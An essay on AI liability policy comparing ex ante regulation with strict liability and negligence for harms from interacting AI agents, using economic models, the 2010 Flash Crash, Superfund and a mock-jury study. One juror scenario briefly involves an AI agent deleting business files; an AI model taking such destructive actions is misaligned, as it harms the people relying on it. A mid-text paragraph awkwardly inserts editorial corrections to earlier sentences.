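# Liability after harm as a substitute for predicting what interacting AI systems will do

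## How liability for harm is meant to replace a regulator's forecast

A government can encourage people to take care over a dangerous activity in two main ways. It can set conditions in advance, such as a licence to run a chemical plant, a speed limit, or a crash test that every new car must pass. Lawyers and economists call this ex ante ("beforehand") regulation. Or it can leave people free to act and make them pay for any harm they do, which is called ex post ("afterwards") liability. Most of this liability belongs to tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever injured them for money, known as damages. Most risky activities are subject to both approaches. A driver, for example, needs a licence and must keep to the speed limit, but must also compensate a cyclist she knocks down.

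Ex ante regulation requires an agency to forecast what could go wrong and how likely it is, and to judge which precautions are worth their cost, usually before the activity has produced much evidence. It is doubtful that anyone can do this for AI systems that act on their own and react to one another. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) argues that even very detailed lists of risks will miss harms that appear only once systems are in use and interacting. On Tran's account, nobody has a full list of the possible harms or knows how likely each one is, a condition economists call Knightian uncertainty, so law and policy should give more thought to what happens after harm has occurred.

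A bolder proposal is to stop asking the regulator for a forecast. The deployer, the firm that puts an AI system to use, would pay for any harm the system causes and would have to carry insurance to ensure the money is available. The deployer may also be the developer, the firm that builds the system. Deployers and their insurers would then do the predicting, and they would lose money when they predicted badly.

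How much forecasting the state avoids depends on which liability rule it picks. Under negligence, an injurer pays only if she took less than due care, the level of care a court considers reasonable. Under strict liability, she pays for the harm she caused however careful she was. Negligence is the usual rule. According to Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005), courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

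### The deployer's sum

Take a deployer under strict liability. It chooses a level of care, x, which might mean hours of testing, human reviewers, or a cap on what an AI agent can spend. It wants to make this total as small as possible:

c(x) + p(x)D

A deployer that takes a level of care x spends c(x) on it. The chance that the system causes harm is p(x), which falls as care rises, and D is the damages a court would award. The deployer's expected damages are p(x)D, so a 2% chance of paying $1,000,000 counts as $20,000. To minimize its total cost, c(x) + p(x)D, the deployer adds care until the last dollar it spends saves just one dollar of expected damages, which happens when c′(x) = −p′(x)D.

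The total cost of the risk to society is c(x) + p(x)H, where H is the victims' loss. If courts set damages D equal to H, the deployer's expected cost equals this total, so a deployer that considers only its own money picks the level of care that a fully informed regulator would have ordered. Shavell credits the first proof to a 1973 article by J. P. Brown.

The state has little to do in this arrangement. A court must determine whether the deployer caused the harm and how large the harm was, both of which concern past events. The deployer does the forecasting, so no official has to estimate p or c or know what precautions exist.

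The forecasting may also fall to an insurer. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008), an encyclopedia entry, considers an insurer that can observe how much care its customer takes. The insurer charges a premium equal to the expected loss, p(x)D, and the deployer minimises the cost of care plus the premium, so it chooses the same level of care, x, as it would without insurance. If the insurer cannot observe care, a fully insured deployer has no reason to be careful. The typical policy therefore covers only part of the loss, and the deployer takes somewhat less care than it should. The scheme thus depends on insurers being able to tell careful deployments from careless ones.

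### Two deployers and one rule

Suppose two firms deploy similar AI agents, and a bad failure by either would cost strangers $1,000,000. A precaution, such as a second system that checks each action before it goes through, costs $20,000. It cuts the chance of harm from 5% to 1% in firm A's line of work, but only from 1.5% to 1% in firm B's.

| | Total cost without the precaution | Total cost with the precaution |
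|---|---|---|
| Deployer A | 50,000 | 20,000 + 10,000 = 30,000 |
| Deployer B | 15,000 | 20,000 + 10,000 = 30,000 |

A regulator who cannot tell A from B sees an average firm, whose risk would fall from 3.25% to 1% with the precaution. That would avoid 22,500 of expected harm for 20,000, so the regulator reasonably orders both firms to take it. The total cost, counting precautions and expected harm, is 60,000. Under strict liability, each firm decides using its own row of the table. A spends 20,000 on the precaution because doing so saves it 40,000 in expected damages. B does not take the precaution, since it would save only 5,000. The total is then 45,000. With no law, neither firm would have a reason to take the precaution, and the total would be 65,000. The regulator's rule therefore captures 5,000 of an available gain of 20,000.

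B runs a 1.5% risk of harm and will still pay the full million if the harm occurs. It has correctly concluded that this precaution is not worth its cost.

The example assumes that A knows its own risk. If A wrongly estimates its unprotected risk at 2.5%, it expects the precaution to save only 15,000 and declines to spend 20,000 on it. The true total then rises back to 65,000, which is worse than under the regulator's crude rule. Under strict liability, A pays for that mistake only after somebody has been harmed. The case for liability therefore depends on deployers forecasting risk at least as well as the state does.

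A negligence rule could in principle produce the same 45,000. Under the best-known test, which comes from the American judge Learned Hand and which Harris (1992) restates, leaving out a precaution is negligent if the probability of the accident times the size of the loss exceeds the burden of the precaution. A court that knew both firms' risks would blame A for going without the precaution and excuse B. But the court would need to know the risks with and without the precaution, so it would have to make, some years later, the same estimate that the regulator could not. The accident itself would help little, because a single failure shows that the harm was possible but is very weak evidence of whether its chance was 1.5% or 5%.

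A court that gets p wrong can do the same damage as an agency that gets it wrong. Suppose the precaution now costs 12,000, and the court, which sees only the average firm, declares it to be due care for everyone. B can spend 12,000 and avoid liability, or go without the precaution and face 15,000 in expected damages. It therefore spends the 12,000, even though the reduction in harm is worth only 5,000. Under strict liability, B would have compared 12,000 with 5,000 and gone without the precaution.

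Negligence also leaves out precautions that a court cannot observe or judge. Shavell's example is how often a driver glances at the rear-view mirror; research and development is another. Courts cannot include these in a standard of due care, so under negligence nobody gains by doing them well. A strictly liable firm gains from anything that lowers the probability of harm, whether or not a court can observe it.

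Under strict liability, people who expect full compensation have less reason to protect themselves. The usual remedy is a defence of contributory negligence, under which a careless victim collects nothing. But a court must then decide how much care the victim should have taken, which requires part of the forecast that liability was meant to replace. With AI, this problem matters more for a business that connects its own systems to a stranger's agent, which can do a lot to protect itself, than for a bystander, who can do almost nothing.

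### How much, and by whom

Risk depends on how much of an activity people undertake as well as how much care they take. Negligence and strict liability lead to different amounts of activity, even when courts make no mistakes. The argument goes back to *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980), which uses the example of taxis. Taxi drivers who take due care will still hit a few pedestrians. Under negligence they owe nothing for those accidents, so fares don't reflect the losses and people take more rides than they would under strict liability, where drivers add the expected losses to the fare.

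Each deployment costs Deployer A 20,000 for the precaution and leaves 10,000 of expected harm. Suppose one more deployment would be worth 25,000 to A. Under negligence, A goes ahead because it takes due care and so pays only the 20,000, which leaves society 5,000 worse off. Under strict liability, A would have to pay the full 30,000, so it does not go ahead. This matters for software because a firm can run another thousand copies of an agent at little cost, and the total risk may depend more on the number of copies than on the care taken with each. A regulator could cap the number, but to set the cap well it would need to know both the value and the risk of each deployment.

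Several parties stand behind an AI system, so a liability rule must also determine which of them should pay. The classic answer, from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, is the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm at least cost. If a developer can remove a flaw once for 50,000, while ten deployers would each have to spend 20,000 to guard against it, or 200,000 in total, the developer should be liable. Shavell points out that this idea assumes either party, acting alone, could have prevented the accident with one definite step. Often each can only lower the risk somewhat. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this point to the data providers, model providers, tool providers and deployers behind an agent, and concludes that any of them who escapes liability will tend to invest too little in safety. Holding only the cheapest avoider liable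 would then prompt only that party to act.

### When liability does better than regulation

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four considerations that determine whether liability or regulation is better for a given activity. He and the other economists who developed this theory did not conclude that liability should replace regulation everywhere.

The first consideration is who knows more about the risk, which also decided the two-deployer example. When private parties know more than the state about their own risks, liability leaves the decision to the better-informed side. In Shavell's illustration, nobody in an agency knows whether the tree I am about to fell will land on my neighbour's garage. When the facts are technical and an expert body holds them, as with many health hazards, the regulator can be better informed.

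Liability works less well when a firm could do more damage than it can pay for, because the firm then has too little to lose. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof.

The chance of escaping suit also weakens a deployer's incentive to prevent harm. Victims may not know who harmed them, or each may have lost too little to justify suing. If they sue only half the time, the deployer treats a loss of 1,000,000 as a loss of 500,000. In principle, a court can correct for this by doubling the award, and this is economists' main justification for punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss. The problem could be serious for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether existing liability law suits general-purpose systems, since victims may struggle to trace a harm to any design choice and responsibility is spread over developers, application builders, deployers and users.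 Tran is more pessimistic and thinks strict and fault-based liability both fit these systems badly.

The last consideration, administrative cost, usually favours liability, because the state runs courts only for the accidents that happen but runs inspections for everybody. The saving is easy to overestimate, since Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. In the two-deployer example, A and B together expect to pay 25,000 in damages. Legal costs at a dollar per dollar would add another 25,000, raising the total cost of strict liability from 45,000 to 70,000. The regulator's rule, at 60,000, would then be cheaper if officials could inspect both firms for less than 10,000.

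Shavell thought existing practice was fairly sensible, with liability used for ordinary accidents between neighbours and strangers, and direct constraint for large risks to health and the environment. In his companion model, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), using both together is generally best. The regulator knows only the average risk and must set one standard for everyone. Firms know their own risk but may be too poor to pay or may never be sued, so the standard is needed for those that liability fails to deter. A state that uses both methods can set the standard lower than it would under regulation alone, because the riskier firms will exceed the minimum for fear of having to pay.

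The paper's numerical example gives a rough idea of how far liability can be diluted and still work. Each firm would cause between 10,000 and 100,000 dollars of harm, and only the firm itself knows its figure. A regulator acting alone would make every firm spend 86.12 dollars on care, the right amount for the average firm.

| Firm's assets | Chance of a suit | Better, if the state can use only one | Best standard if the state uses both |
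|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 90% | Liability | 70 |
| 70,000 | 65% | Liability | 76 |
| 60,000 | 50% | Regulation | 86.12 |

In the bottom row, liability is so weak that adding it to regulation changes nothing. At the other extreme, where firms can always pay and victims always sue, the best regulatory standard is zero and liability alone is enough. Both extremes are rare, so combining liability with regulation is usually best. This result is awkward for anyone hoping to do without ex ante rules, because their best argument comes from the same theory.

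A tax is another way to charge for risk without dictating precautions. Shavell's *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2011) compares the two approaches. To set a tax equal to expected harm, the state must estimate that harm in advance for every kind of firm, so a tax requires a forecast just as a rule does. To impose liability, the state only has to measure the harm that occurs. Shavell gives the example of an oil tanker, whose danger depends on details such as the strength of its hull, the training of its crew and the fisheries along its route, far too many for any tax schedule to include. A flat tax on each deployment would have the same problem. Deployer A would owe the same amount with or without the precaution, so it would have no reason to buy it.

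A tax has a clear advantage over liability because people must pay it even if nobody sues them. Shavell recommends imposing full liability and adding a tax only for the part that liability misses. If victims sue four times in five, the tax should cover the remaining fifth of the expected harm. A tax may be better than liability where sources are hard to trace and each unit of a pollutant does about the same damage, as with much air pollution.

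### When the risk depends on other firms' systems

So far, p, the chance of harm, has depended only on the deployer's choice of x. This no longer holds for interaction harm, which arises from how several systems respond to one another and which none of them would have caused alone. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe failures that do not break down into failures of individual agents, and that no single organisation's controls can address once the agents belong to different firms.

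For two deployers, A and B, A's sum becomes c(x_A) + p(x_A, x_B)D, where B chooses x_B. Suppose A's risk of harm is 5% because of how B's agent reacts to A's agent, and would be 1.5% if B had built its system more cautiously. The same 20,000 precaution is then worth 40,000 to A in the first case and 5,000 in the second, though A's system is identical in both. To choose well, A has to forecast B's conduct. A's own safety record is a poor guide because it depends on which systems A's agent happened to meet last year. Each firm may also hold back because it expects the other to act.

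It matters a good deal who owns the systems. Reid and colleagues distinguish three kinds of deployment: those in which one organisation governs every agent, shared platforms with agreed rules, and the open internet, where agents meet counterparties that nobody vouches for. When one firm owns the whole fleet, the original formula still applies, however strangely the agents behave together, because that firm bears the whole loss and can test the whole fleet. On a shared platform, participants can at least agree by contract who pays, but those contracts do nothing for an injured outsider, who must rely on general tort law.

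The last sentence above was garbled and should read: "Those contracts don't help an injured outsider, who must rely on general tort law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a British legal taskforce has left open how the two fit together when many agents are involved." In the tree example, "I am about to fell" should read "a householder is about to fell", and "my neighbour's" should read "a neighbour's".

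On the open internet, even the cause of a harm may be impossible to establish. *Operational Agency* (2026) considers an agent that picks up its strategies from thousands of others on a platform built for agents, and concludes that its harmful act may not be traceable to any one person's choices. Such cases are still mostly in the future. The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 ran many agents but rarely set out to connect them.

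Making two parties pay each other for the harm they cause does not give them enough incentive to avoid it. *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, 2019) gives the example of two driverless cars that collide, costing each owner 25,000 dollars. Under strict liability, each owner pays the other 25,000 dollars, so the payments cancel and each bears only half of the 50,000-dollar total loss, as if there were no liability. Shavell proposes that both owners pay the state instead. Each then bears 50,000 dollars, its own loss plus the payment, and has the right incentive to avoid the collision.

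Interaction between AI systems also weakens the argument that deployers know more about the risk than regulators do. A deployer knows its own system and customers, but a regulator or platform operator who can watch the whole market may know more about how the systems affect one another. Shavell's 1983 model includes a similar case, in which only the regulator can see part of the risk, and the best standard rises when that part is larger than firms suppose. If Tran is right about the depth of the uncertainty, perhaps nobody can estimate p. Strict liability would still give deployers a reason to find out what they can and to limit their exposure to systems they do not understand. That would be useful, but much less than liability was meant to achieve.

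There are three objections to relying on liability instead of a regulator's forecast. First, when many parties contribute to a harm, a court may be unable to determine who caused it, and a party that expects to pay for only a share of the harm has too little reason to prevent it. Second, a firm with few assets can lose only what it owns, however much harm it could cause. Third, payment cannot repair some losses, above all mass death.

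## The Flash Crash of 2010 and losses with many contributors

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed in a few minutes and recovered within about half an hour. The episode is a good test of the objection about harm with many contributors, because investigators later had a record of every trade in the market where it began. Trading programs from many firms reacted to one another, and no single program seems to have been enough to bring prices down. The programs were much simpler than today's AI agents, but a court would face the same difficulty with AI agents.

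### One sale and many reactions

Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, published the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, that September. They traced the crash to one very large sale. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, when worries about European government debt had already unsettled prices, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that rises and falls with the S&P 500 index of large American companies, so shareholders can sell it as protection against a fall. The staff did not name the seller, but press reports had widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

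The company left the selling to a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within seconds and try not to hold much at any time, bought many of the first contracts. They soon wanted to sell them, but few other buyers had appeared, so the firms traded the contracts back and forth among themselves. In the fourteen seconds before 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The selling program counted these trades as volume, so it sold faster.

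By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The E-mini had lost nearly 5% in three and a half minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) gives an example of what then happened on the stock exchanges: shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. E-mini prices had already started to rise after a five-second pause in trading, and by 3:08 they had nearly returned to their earlier level.

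### Who contributed, and how much

It is hard to say how much the high-frequency firms contributed to the crash, but they may well have deepened it by trading as they usually did. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (a different paper with the same title), sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts by their behaviour over the previous three days and identified 16 as high-frequency traders. These accounts responded to price changes on 6 May in the same way as before. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, so they were not going to absorb a sale of 75,000. Shortly before the pause they also sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively, and prices fell sharply as they did so.

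The size of the sale doesn't explain the crash either. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) used some 400,000 orders in individual American shares to fit a formula for how far large orders move prices, then applied it to the futures market. The formula predicts that a sale of this size would lower prices by 0.61%, but they fell by 5.12%. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that the speed of the selling explains some of the difference. More conventional estimates, which assume that a sale moves the price in proportion to the fraction of the market sold, predict a fall of only 0.03%.

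Both the seller and the exchange considered the sale unremarkable. In its reply to the official findings, CME Group (2010), which runs the Chicago exchange, said that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and that its own markets had "functioned properly". The seller, Waddell & Reed, said in a statement in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* that it was one of about 250 firms trading the contract during the fall, and that the market normally absorbs trades of this size easily.

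In April 2015, London police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader who worked on his own account. American prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply and demand. The following year, he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) summarises a consent order in which Sarao admitted using a spoofing program for more than four hours on the day of the crash. The program's orders made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the E-mini market. It stopped at 2:40 p.m. New York time, a minute or two before the steepest fall.

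Aldrich and colleagues doubt that Sarao caused the crash. They reconstructed the full list of waiting orders, millisecond by millisecond, and found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had almost no effect on later prices. They think the big sale and the nervous market were enough to cause the crash. They concede that some trading programs might have been watching for such distant orders, in which case nobody can rule out an effect. The court had accepted that Sarao contributed to an imbalance in the market, but in an agreed order, which is weaker evidence than a finding after a contested trial.

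Sarao had to hand over $12.9 million in gains and pay a penalty of twice that amount. Both sums depended on his profits from years of spoofing, so they don't measure how much of the crash he caused. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), the criminal case ended in January 2020 with a year of home detention, on top of the four months he had already spent in a London jail.

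### What a victim would have to prove

Suppose every trader had been strictly liable for losses its trading caused, and someone who sold shares at the bottom of the crash sued. She would have to prove causation, usually by showing that her loss would not have happened but for the defendant's act.

The mutual fund company probably meets the but-for test, since both the official account and Aldrich and colleagues treat its sale as the trigger. The high-frequency firms may meet it too, because the selling program would have sold more slowly without their rapid reselling. Aldrich and colleagues also suggest that any of the millions of actions in the market that day could have set off the crash. When a harm needs several contributors, the test makes each of them a cause of the whole harm. But if two sales would each have been enough to start the crash, the test makes neither a cause, because either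 seller can truthfully say that it would have happened anyway. Courts have long made an exception for that situation, but to apply it they must know that each sale would have been enough. Nobody can rerun the afternoon of 6 May to find out, and outside analysts have never had the code of the programs involved.

Firms that stopped buying would have escaped liability. No one in the E-mini market had a duty to keep trading, and courts rarely treat a refusal to trade as the cause of a loss. Yet the crash was so deep because buyers disappeared. Strict liability for trades might have encouraged more firms to stop buying, because stopping is the safest course for a liable firm when prices start to fall.

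Courts usually narrow the list of causes by asking whether the harm was a foreseeable result of what the defendant did. Aldrich and colleagues apply this test to Sarao, arguing that even if his orders were a but-for cause, neither he nor anybody else could have expected them to crash the market. The argument is plausible, but it seriously weakens the case for using liability in place of prediction. Liability is most needed for harms that a regulator could not foresee, and a foreseeability test would excuse deployers from paying for many of them. A statute could avoid this by dropping the test or by defining the relevant harm broadly enough that some instance of it is always foreseeable.

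A court might prefer to assign each contributor a percentage of the loss. By Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula, the fund company's sale accounts for about an eighth of the fall. But the formula estimates the sale's effect in a market that absorbs it normally. If the crash would not have happened without the sale, then the company caused all of it, and other contributors may have too. Contributions to a harm that arises from interaction need not add up to 100%, so a court that divides the loss is partly deciding who ought to pay.

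The size of the loss is uncertain as well. Anyone who sold Accenture at one cent lost almost $40 a share, and the buyer gained the same amount, until the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. Damages equal to all the sellers' losses would have been much larger than the loss to society, which is the loss a deployer must take into account to choose the right level of care. Courts in common-law countries usually don't make a careless stranger pay for purely financial losses, so most of these sellers would have had no claim anyway.

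### Three deployers and one loss

Suppose that a court somehow solves the problem of causation. It still has to divide the bill, and the division changes what deployers do.

Three firms deploy AI agents that deal with one another. If no firm takes precautions, the expected loss to outsiders is 1,500. Each firm can take a precaution that costs 250 and cuts the expected loss by 400, so all three precautions are worth taking.

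| Firms taking the precaution | Cost of precautions | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| One | 250 | 1,100 | 1,350 |
| Two | 500 | 700 | 1,200 |
| Three | 750 | 300 | 1,050 |

If the firms are strictly liable in equal shares, a firm that takes the precaution spends 250 to remove 400 of expected loss. It would have paid only a third of that loss, so it saves 133 and is 117 worse off. This is true whatever it expects the others to do, so no firm takes the precaution and the total stays at 1,500. With two firms, each would save only 200, which is still less than the 250 it would spend. A single firm that ran all three systems would take all three precautions, because it would save the full 400 from each.

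Charging every firm the whole loss restores its incentive to take the precaution. A firm then saves the full 400 by spending 250, so all three take the precaution and the expected loss falls to 300. But each firm expects to pay that 300, so their expected payments total 900, three times the expected loss. If the victims received all the money, they would be better off after an accident than before, so the surplus would have to go to the state. Shavell's proposal that each side in a collision between two driverless cars should pay the state applies the same idea to two parties.

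The economist Bengt Holmström proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that cleverer shares would not help. He was writing about partners who produce something together and divide the proceeds, when nobody can observe how hard each of them worked. Applied to losses, the argument is short. Let L be the loss and Dᵢ(L) the amount that firm i pays when the loss is L. A firm takes the right amount of care only if its own payment falls by a full dollar for each dollar of loss that it prevents, so Dᵢ′(L) must equal 1 for every firm. But if the payments always add up to the loss, then

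D₁′(L) + D₂′(L) + D₃′(L) = 1

and the three slopes cannot each equal 1. Any rule that divides the loss exactly, using only the size of the loss, leaves at least one firm with too little reason to take care. Holmström's way out was to let an outsider break the link between what the team produces and what its members receive. The state does this when it charges each firm the whole loss and keeps the surplus.

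The state could refund the surplus without weakening the incentive, provided that the refund did not depend on what the firms did. If it paid each firm 200 at the start, the firms' net payments would come to 300 on average, the same as the loss. But setting the refund at 200 requires an estimate of the expected loss in advance, which is the forecast that liability was supposed to make unnecessary. A mistake in the refund would still do less damage than a mistake in a safety rule, because it would affect how many firms enter the business but not how much care they take.

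Full charges also give firms a reason to hide accidents. After an accident that costs the victim 300,000, the three firms would owe 900,000 between them, and all of them would gain by quietly paying the victim 400,000 to say nothing. So a system of full charges needs somebody other than the victim to find out about accidents.

### Why negligence can do better

Negligence avoids the problem of shares in a different way. Suppose a court rules that due care requires the precaution. If two of the firms take it and the third does not, the third owes the whole loss as the only careless party. It expects that loss to be 700, and it can avoid owing any of it by spending 250 on the precaution. If one other firm is also careless, the third firm would owe 550, and if both are, it would owe 500. Spending 250 is still cheaper in either case, so all three firms take the precaution, and nobody has to pay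 more than the loss.

William Landes and Richard Posner worked this out for several injurers in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (1980), and Lewis Kornhauser and Richard Revesz generalized the analysis in *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (1989). Negligence works here because a firm that meets the standard owes nothing, so a careless firm cannot shift part of the damages to careful firms. The result depends on the careless firm paying in full. If the court made it pay only a third, on the ground that the other two systems also helped cause the accident, the firm would owe 233 on average and would prefer that to spending 250.

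Holmström's theorem does not apply to negligence, because the court looks at each firm's conduct as well as the size of the loss. But the court must again estimate the risk to set due care, which is harder with several firms. Shavell points out that when two parties' care affects the same risk, a court generally cannot work out due care for even one of them without knowing how the risk depends on the care both take. For interacting AI systems, the court would have to know how each system behaves alongside the others.

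A court could have seen, without a theory of market crashes, that Waddell & Reed had an easy precaution available on 6 May, because the company had used it before. According to CFTC and SEC staff, it had made an earlier sale of the same size using some manual trading and programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell in that earlier sale, and about twenty minutes on 6 May. Past practice would not have helped a court judge the high-frequency firms. They behaved on 6 May as they normally did, so a court could have called them careless only by condemning their everyday conduct.

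Under a negligence rule, victims also get no compensation when everyone has taken due care. In the three-firm example, they still bear an expected loss of 300. If careful systems can combine to do harm that no one expected, many victims of interaction harm will go uncompensated.

### Making sure the victim is paid

Most legal rules for dividing a loss among liable parties are meant to get the victim paid. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole sum from any one of them. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which a victim who is 1% at fault has lost $100,000 and the two defendants are 1% and 98% at fault. The victim can collect $99,000 from the defendant who was 1% at fault, which is useful if the other defendant can't pay.

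The defendant who paid can then sue the other for its share, which is called a contribution suit. This is fairer, but it brings back the incentive problem. If the three deployers are strictly liable, and contribution suits always succeed and cost nothing, each ends up with a third of the loss and none takes the precaution. Without contribution, the result depends on whom victims choose to sue. If they always pick the richest firm, only that firm takes the precaution, for a total of 1,350. Under negligence, contribution doesn't change how much care firms take as long as they all meet the standard. Landes and Posner defended the old common-law rule against contribution because it saves the cost of a second lawsuit.

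Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share of the damages, so the victim is not fully compensated if one of them has disappeared or has no money. Many American states use a compromise in which only a defendant with at least 50% or 51% of the fault can be made to pay the other defendants' shares. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions allocates fault between developers and deployers in discrimination cases based on how much each contributed.

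Market-share liability applies when victims cannot identify who injured them. The Supreme Court of California created it in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone, during pregnancy, and Sindell later developed tumours. About 200 companies had sold DES made to the same formula, and nobody could say which of them had made the pills her mother took. The court let Sindell sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would be liable for a percentage of the judgment equal to its market share, unless it proved that it had not made those pills.

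Over many such cases, each company pays for roughly the harm its own pills did, which seems to match the aim of strict liability. But the rule weakens each company's incentive to take further precautions. If a company with a third of the market made its pills safer and prevented 400 of harm, its own bill would fall by only 133, as in the three-deployer example. This hardly mattered for DES, because the danger lay in the formula and the best precaution was to sell less of the drug. AI agents differ widely in how they are built and supervised, so dividing liability by market share would overcharge careful deployers and undercharge reckless ones. Each DES victim had also been harmed by one unknown company, whereas an interaction harm may come from all of the companies together.

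The United States has tried strict liability with many contributors on a large scale through Superfund, a 1980 law on polluted sites. Past and present owners of a site are liable for cleaning it up, as are companies whose waste ended up there and some of those who transported it. They are liable even if they were careful, and liability is usually joint and several if nobody can separate one company's pollution from another's. The government can therefore pursue a few large companies for the whole cost, and those companies then look for other contributors to sue, sometimes hundreds of them.

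*Superfund and Transaction Costs* (1992), by Jan Paul Acton and Lloyd Dixon of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, examined the records of four national insurers and five very large industrial companies. Legal and other transaction costs made up 88% of the insurers' spending on Superfund claims, mostly from disputes with their own customers over coverage and from defending those customers. For the industrial companies, the figure was 21%. A second RAND report, by Dixon, Deborah Drezner and James Hammitt in 1993, looked at private spending at 18 sites and put transaction costs at 32%.

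The insurers' figure should worry anyone who expects insurance to make liability work, but the figure for AI would probably be lower. Superfund applied to waste that companies had dumped decades earlier, so insurers and customers fought over policies written without such a law in mind. Legal work also comes early in a clean-up, before most of the digging. Transaction costs at the 18 sites were 32% of spending, or about 47 cents for each dollar of clean-up, which is less than the dollar or more per dollar that Shavell reports for ordinary accident suits.

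A contributor that cannot pay is a harder problem. At a site in Arvin, California, a chemical distributor polluted its own land and a plot leased from two railway companies, then ran out of money. The trial judge calculated the railways' share from the area of their plot, the length of the lease and the chemicals spilled there. He got about 6% and raised it by half, to 9%, to allow for error. The US Supreme Court accepted that figure in *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), which left the government with most of the bill. Under joint and several liability, the railways would have paid for nearly everything, though the distributor had done the polluting. The judge could at least measure land and years, but it is difficult to think of a comparable measure for two AI agents whose replies to each other caused the harm.

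### How jurors divide fault with an AI system

In the United States, juries often decide these shares, and when an AI system is involved, they can also blame the system, which cannot pay. Nguyen and colleagues tested how jurors handle this in a study published in November 2026. They asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors, each in two of four cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and an agent's deletion of business files.

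The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, so they divided the fault again among the other three. In the last round, some learned about a rule under which a small change in fault at a threshold greatly changes who pays. A calculator showed them the sums as they typed.

About 36% of jurors blamed the AI system in at least one case. When they could no longer do so, they moved at least some of its share to the victim or the user, rather than all of it to the deployer, in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%). One juror first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. In the second round, the same juror assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the user.

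The 73% figure assumes that the deployer should take over all of its system's fault. If the remaining parties should instead absorb that fault in proportion to their existing shares, as American courts usually do with the share of a party that cannot pay, then blame shifted to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%). The lower figure is probably the better measure of bias, but it still means that some victims would receive less because an AI system was involved.

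Thresholds had little effect on the jurors. Only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed a threshold after the juror had learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that had not. Across the four rules combined, the shift in the victim's favour was 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). Nguyen and colleagues conclude that states could safely introduce joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI, since jurors would be unlikely to invent fault to make a company with money pay.

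The evidence on ordinary joint and several liability is fairly good. Most of the jurors who learned about that rule had given the deployer no fault, and only two verdicts moved the deployer's share above zero. For the version with a 51% threshold, the estimated shift was 6.8 points and the interval runs up to 14.9, so a sizeable effect remains possible. The jurors worked online without lawyers or other jurors to argue with, and each case involved a single AI system. Dividing fault among the deployers of several interacting systems would presumably be harder. Strict liability would remove the question of the deployer's fault, though a jury might still reduce the award for the victim's own carelessness.

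### Making the exchange or platform pay

One obvious response is to make a single party liable, the one that can observe all the others. On a stock market that is the exchange. For AI agents it might be the operator of a platform on which they trade or work together. In the three-deployer example, a platform that had to pay the whole loss would save 400 for each precaution its members took, so it would gain by requiring all three for entry, even if it refunded the 250 that each one cost. Nobody would have to work out the members' shares of the loss, and the victim would know whom to sue. The platform may also be the cheapest cost avoider.

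The E-mini market suits this proposal well. All trading in the contract takes place on one exchange, whose records identify the account behind every trade. Other traders see prices and quantities but not names, so only the exchange could have known on 6 May that one customer was making the largest change in position any trader had made that year. It could have required selling programs to include a price limit, or slowed any account that sold too fast for the buyers available. CME Group's claim that its markets had functioned properly would have been no defence under strict liability, and the exchange would have had a strong financial reason to find out what could go wrong.

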